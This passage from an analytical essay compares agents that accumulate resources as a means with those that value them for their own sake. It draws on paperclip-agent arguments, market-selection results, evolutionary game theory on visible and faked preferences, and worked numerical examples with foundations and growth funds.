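Arbital's *Instrumental goals are almost-equally as tractable as terminal goals* argues that this step adds little. In its example, an agent that wants paperclips also wants to control matter, which requires probes, which require titanium, which requires rails for a cart. Each task must avoid interfering with the ones it serves, but laying rails rarely requires considering what will eventually become of the titanium. An agent that wanted to hoard matter would need almost the same chain of tasks, and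 either agent would spend most of its thinking on designing probes and factories.

Similarly, good chess programs search for moves that help win the game. They don't have one part that protects the queen at all costs and another that tries to control the center, because such fixed goals would conflict.

Arbital adds that a competent agent could spare 5% more computation to keep its plans consistent with a demanding goal. That answers the claim that such agents can't be competent, but even a small disadvantage can matter in a long competition. If the extra thinking reduced the foundation's growth from 5% to 4.75% a year, a growth fund that started at the same size would be 13% larger after 50 years and about 11 times as large after 1,000. The real disadvantage is probably smaller, because computation is only one of the costs of growth and its share can shrink as the fund grows. A planner who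 costs one unit a year uses up 1% of a fund of 100 units, but less than 0.1% of a fund of 1,147.

This final step may take human organizations much more effort. Christiano remarks that organizations find it hard to expand as a means without compromising their values, which suggests that the difficulty has more to do with reaching agreement than with calculation. The foundation's directors might argue for months about whether a profitable investment fits their mission, while the managers would buy it without that debate.

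### Goals that get lost in copying

Competition can also correct some copying errors but not others. Suppose endowments create new endowments that inherit their motives. If a growth fund's successor cares less about growth, it grows more slowly, and competitors crowd it out. If a well-building foundation's successor wants to build statues instead, it may gather resources just as fast, in which case competition doesn't remove it.

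Suppose that in each generation one lineage in a thousand loses its original motive. Growth funds that stop valuing growth grow 5% less per generation. The share of such funds rises to 0.001/0.05 = 2%, where competition removes them as fast as copying errors produce them. Foundations that stop valuing wells grow as fast as before, and none regains the motive, so the share that still values wells after n generations is 0.999ⁿ.

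| Generations | Growth funds that still want growth | Foundations that still want wells |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 98% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 98% | 37% |
| 10,000 | 98% | 0.005% |

A foundation that now wants statues still values money as a means, so it doesn't follow that 63% of the foundations will come to value money for its own sake within 1,000 generations. But if a foundation's directors come to love the fund itself, as Mill thought people often do with money, competition will help preserve that motive.

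The managers of a growth fund might also change in the other direction and take up a cause. If they were a quarter as likely to do this as a foundation's directors were to start valuing the fund for itself, foundations with some distant goal would settle at 20% of the total. The eventual mix depends on how often each change happens, even if both kinds of endowment always grow equally fast.

Careful copying can prevent most of these losses. Shulman pointed out, in discussing space probes, that computers can compare redundant copies of their instructions. Suppose a lineage keeps three copies of its goal, each with an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of damage per generation, and restores any copy that differs from the other two. Two or more copies would be damaged in the same generation only about three times in a million, so 99.7% of lineages would still have their goal after 1,000 generations.

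An agent that wants wells has good reason to spend resources on this protection. Arbital similarly argues that an agent that wants paperclips won't build subagents that hoard resources and never give them back, even if those subagents need fewer resources to run.

However, to keep its goal, an agent must be able to specify what its successors want. Foundations have to hire people who already have values, and extra copies of a charter don't prevent errors that everyone shares. If all the directors gradually come to believe that keeping the foundation strong matters more than wells, the foundation can lose its goal even with three perfect copies of the charter.

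### Markets reward patience

Economists have studied whether market selection eventually leaves wealth with the traders who reason best. In a passage quoted in *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007), Armen Alchian argued in 1950 that firms need only do better than their actual competitors, whatever their reasons for succeeding, because "the award goes to the relatively fastest, even if all the competitors loaf".

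Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, describe each trader by three things: how much they value different amounts of consumption, how patient they are, and what they believe about chance events. The measure of patience is the trader's discount factor, β. A trader's survival index is

ln β − I,

where I measures how far the trader's beliefs are from the truth. If event s has probability ρₛ and the trader thinks it is ρ′ₛ, then I is the sum of ρₛ ln(ρₛ/ρ′ₛ) over all events. It is zero when the beliefs are correct.

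Any trader whose index is below the highest in the market eventually consumes almost nothing. The function by which traders value consumption doesn't appear in the index. The table gives an example in which traders bet on a fair coin.

| Trader | Discount factor | Believed chance of heads | Survival index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.95 | 50% | −0.0513 |
| Mistaken | 0.96 | 60% | −0.0612 |
| Mistaken but very patient | 0.97 | 60% | −0.0509 |

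The accurate trader outlasts the first mistaken one but loses to the very patient one, who saves enough to make up for bad bets. Sandroni (2000) proved in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?* that when traders are equally patient, those who make accurate predictions prosper most.

Blume and Easley's traders value only consumption, but a taste for wealth can work like extra patience. Suppose a trader values each year's consumption c by ln c and faces no other reason to save. The best plan is to save a fraction β of their wealth each year and consume the rest. If the trader also values the wealth they keep, k, so that each year is worth ln c + θ ln k, the best fraction to save becomes

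(β + θ)/(1 + θ).

With β = 0.95 and θ = 0.25, this is 1.20/1.25 = 0.96. The trader saves exactly as much as someone with a discount factor of 0.96 and no fondness for wealth. If the trader earns the same returns as one who saves 95%, the trader will be about 2.8 times as rich after 100 years and almost 190 times as rich after 500.

So a taste for wealth can give a trader an advantage, but patience can give the same advantage to a trader without that taste. The well foundation saves everything until year 50, so until then its wealth grows faster than that of any trader who earns the same rate of return but consumes even 4% of their wealth a year.

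The survival index relies on complete markets, in which people can trade claims on every possible event, and on an economy that doesn't grow too quickly. *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) shows that when markets are incomplete, how people value consumption can affect their survival. Over-optimistic traders may push asset prices so high that accurate traders prefer to consume more and save less. The accurate traders then gradually lose their wealth, although each of their choices is sensible.

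A firm can also go bankrupt by paying out money too early. Blume and Easley describe a 1999 result by Dutta and Radner about firms that maximize the expected value of what they pay their owners. Such firms limit how much they retain, so a long enough run of losses can bankrupt them. Suppose a firm starts with 50 units and each year has a 60% chance of gaining 10 and a 40% chance of losing 10. If it keeps everything, it has a 13% chance of ever going bankrupt. If it pays out everything above 50 units, five losses in a row will always bankrupt it, so its chance of bankruptcy within 500 years is at least 64%.

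### Fewer signatures among the survivors

When competition removes agents that stop or spend early, it also removes much of the evidence about motives. In the earlier satiation example, half of instrumental accumulators but only a tenth of terminal ones had bounded wants. If competition begins with 100 of each and removes all those with bounded wants, 50 instrumental and 90 terminal accumulators remain. The odds that a survivor is terminal are then 1.8 to 1. Waiting to see whether it stops won't change those odds, because none of the survivors stop.

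Selection makes other signs of the difference rarer too. Directors who gamble for one deep well either lose their fund or reach their target and spend it. Those who accept good offers for their units grow more slowly, and those who fear confiscation dig early. The surviving directors are likely to be patient and have very large goals, and their behavior looks most like the managers'.

However, competition can only remove tendencies that have affected growth or survival. If no pipeline has ever made wells worthless, competition hasn't removed the directors who would stop accumulating wells if one did. The first such pipeline could therefore still reveal their motive, even after centuries of selection.

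### When others can see the motive

So far, other agents have responded only to what accumulators do. Observability is the degree to which they can also see what an accumulator values. If they respond to what they see, an accumulator's values can affect its success even before it acts.

Economists study this with the indirect evolutionary approach, which Güth and Yaari introduced in 1992. Agents' preferences determine their actions, their actions determine their success, and their success determines which preferences spread.

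Alger (2022), in *Evolutionarily stable preferences*, gives the example of two people fishing in the same lake. If one puts in effort x and the other puts in y, the first gains

(10 − y/2)x − x².

The first term is the value of the catch, which is lower when the other person fishes more, and the second is the cost of the effort. Two ordinary fishers, who want only to maximize their own gain, each put in 4 units of effort and gain 16. Alger then introduces a spiteful fisher, who counts half of the other's gain as a loss. An ordinary fisher who can see this expects the spiteful one to fish hard, so cuts back to 3.87. The spiteful fisher puts in 4.52 and gains 16.02.

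A fondness for fish works even better. Suppose some fishers value their catch 5% above what it brings them.

| Type of fisher | Gain against an ordinary fisher | Gain against the same type |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 16.00 | 16.00 |
| Spiteful | 16.02 | 14.81 |
| Fond of fish | 16.07 | 15.65 |

An ordinary fisher gains 14.98 against a spiteful one, more than another spiteful fisher would, so spite stops spreading at about 13% of the population. But an ordinary fisher gains 15.57 against a fond one, less than another fond fisher would. Fond fishers also gain more than ordinary ones do against ordinary opponents, so they eventually replace the ordinary fishers, although everyone then gains less than before.

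Fondness for fish gives an advantage only if other fishers can see it. If fond fishers are rare and ordinary fishers can't recognize them, the ordinary fishers continue to put in 4. A fond fisher then puts in 4.2 and gains only 15.96, so selection slowly removes the fondness.

### What can last at different levels of observability

Even the fond fishers may not last if other preferences can appear. Newcomers could use what economists call a secret handshake. They would recognize each other, put in 3.33 when they met and gain 16.67 each, while treating everyone else as the fond fishers do.

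Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007), in *Evolution of Preferences*, allow for such newcomers and ask which outcomes are stable. Their answer depends on what agents can see:

- If agents can see each other's preferences, a stable outcome must be efficient, which here means that it gives them the largest possible total payoff.
- If they can't, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can gain by changing their action alone. Every strict equilibrium, in which anyone who changed would lose, is stable.
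- If they sometimes can, an inefficient strict equilibrium may be unstable however small the chance of seeing each other's preferences.

A hunting game shows why. A hunter who chases a hare gets 1, two who chase a stag together get 3 each, and one who chases a stag alone gets nothing. Suppose everyone hunts hares. If newcomers can't recognize each other, any who hunt stags will almost always hunt alone. If they can, and they make up 1% of the population, they can hunt stags together and hares with everyone else. They then get 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 3 = 1.02 on average. Even if they recognize each other only a tenth of the time, they get 1.002, still more than the 1 that everyone else gets.

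This works only if a newcomer can sometimes be sure about a partner. *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"* (Pardo, 2017) shows that every strict equilibrium remains stable if the signals are almost uninformative, however often agents receive them. If signals are right only 51% of the time, a partner who gives a newcomer a promising signal is still about 99% likely to be a hare hunter.

A penalty for complexity can also block the handshake. DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that agents need a more complex strategy to treat their own kind differently. In the hunting game, newcomers who make up 1% of the population gain only 0.02 from recognizing each other, so they can't spread if recognition lowers their payoff by 0.03. An inefficient population could then last, including one full of people who are too fond of resources.

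### Deterrence and choice of partners

Visible motives could affect whether accumulators survive when someone threatens their stock. In the earlier case of a 10% hazard, the managers were willing to spend half their fund on a court battle, while the directors preferred to dig wells immediately. Suppose a raider has to spend 5 units to attack and gets nothing if the owners fight. A raider who can see their motives leaves the managers alone, but attacks the directors if they can use only half of their fund before the raider arrives, since the other 50 units can be taken. Managers then survive more often because others know how attached they are to the fund.

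The directors lose less by this if they can dig faster, because the raider has nothing to gain once the money is spent. They can also commit to fighting, for example by paying lawyers in advance to defend the fund whatever happens. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that when agents can commit to a fixed action, visible altruism or spite is no longer the only stable way to influence others. By analogy, the directors' contract with the lawyers can deter raiders as well as a love of money can.

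Choosing partners may favor the directors instead. Suppose two endowments would earn 6% a year by pooling their funds, but either could run off with the pool. Two foundations that both want wells have little to fear from each other, since either would spend the money on wells. If they recognize this and pool their funds, each one's share is worth 1,842 units by year 50, compared with 1,147 if they invest separately. Managers who each want a large fund of their own can't trust each other this way. Neither can a foundation that wants wells and one that wants hospitals, so the advantage comes from sharing a goal.

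In *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice*, Wang and Wu (2026) study what happens when agents choose whom to interact with. Purely selfish agents can get stuck in arrangements that waste resources, while agents who care only about the total payoff may let partners take too much of it. A type they call "parochial efficient" avoids both problems. These agents value only partnerships with their own kind, and within those they want the largest possible total payoff. They do at least as well on average as any competing type, even when agents can't see each other's preferences.

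A parochial agent gives up nothing it values by leaving an outsider for a possible partner of its own kind. A well foundation that cared only about projects with other well foundations would behave similarly. But Wang and Wu assume that agents can change partners easily, and two endowments that have already pooled their money may not be able to.

### Pretending to have another motive

If a visible motive brings advantages, others have reason to fake it. The growth fund's managers might claim to love wells so that a foundation will pool its money with them. *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences* (Heller and Mohlin, 2019) therefore lets the ability to deceive evolve along with preferences. In its model, agents can give up some fitness for greater cognitive sophistication, which sometimes lets them mislead less sophisticated opponents about what they want and intend to do. When deception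 fails, agents see each other's preferences.

They find that in almost all games only efficient outcomes can be stable, even if deception is cheap and easy. But efficiency alone isn't enough. If agents also have a way to punish those who deviate, an efficient outcome is stable exactly when

gain from deviating < effective cost of deception.

The effective cost is the cost of greater sophistication divided by the chance that it fools the least sophisticated opponents, at the level of sophistication where this ratio is smallest.

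Suppose the managers of the pooled fund would gain 10 units by running off with the money, and learning to pose as well-lovers costs 2 units. If the pose works a tenth of the time, the average cost per success is 2/0.1 = 20 units, which is more than the gain, so honest pooling can last. If it works half the time, the average cost per success is only 4 units, which is less than the gain, so honest pooling is unstable.

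Directors can pretend too, by claiming that they would fight for the fund no matter how much they lost. If they can do this easily and convincingly, raiders have less reason to believe anyone who makes the same claim, so the managers' real attachment to their money protects them less.
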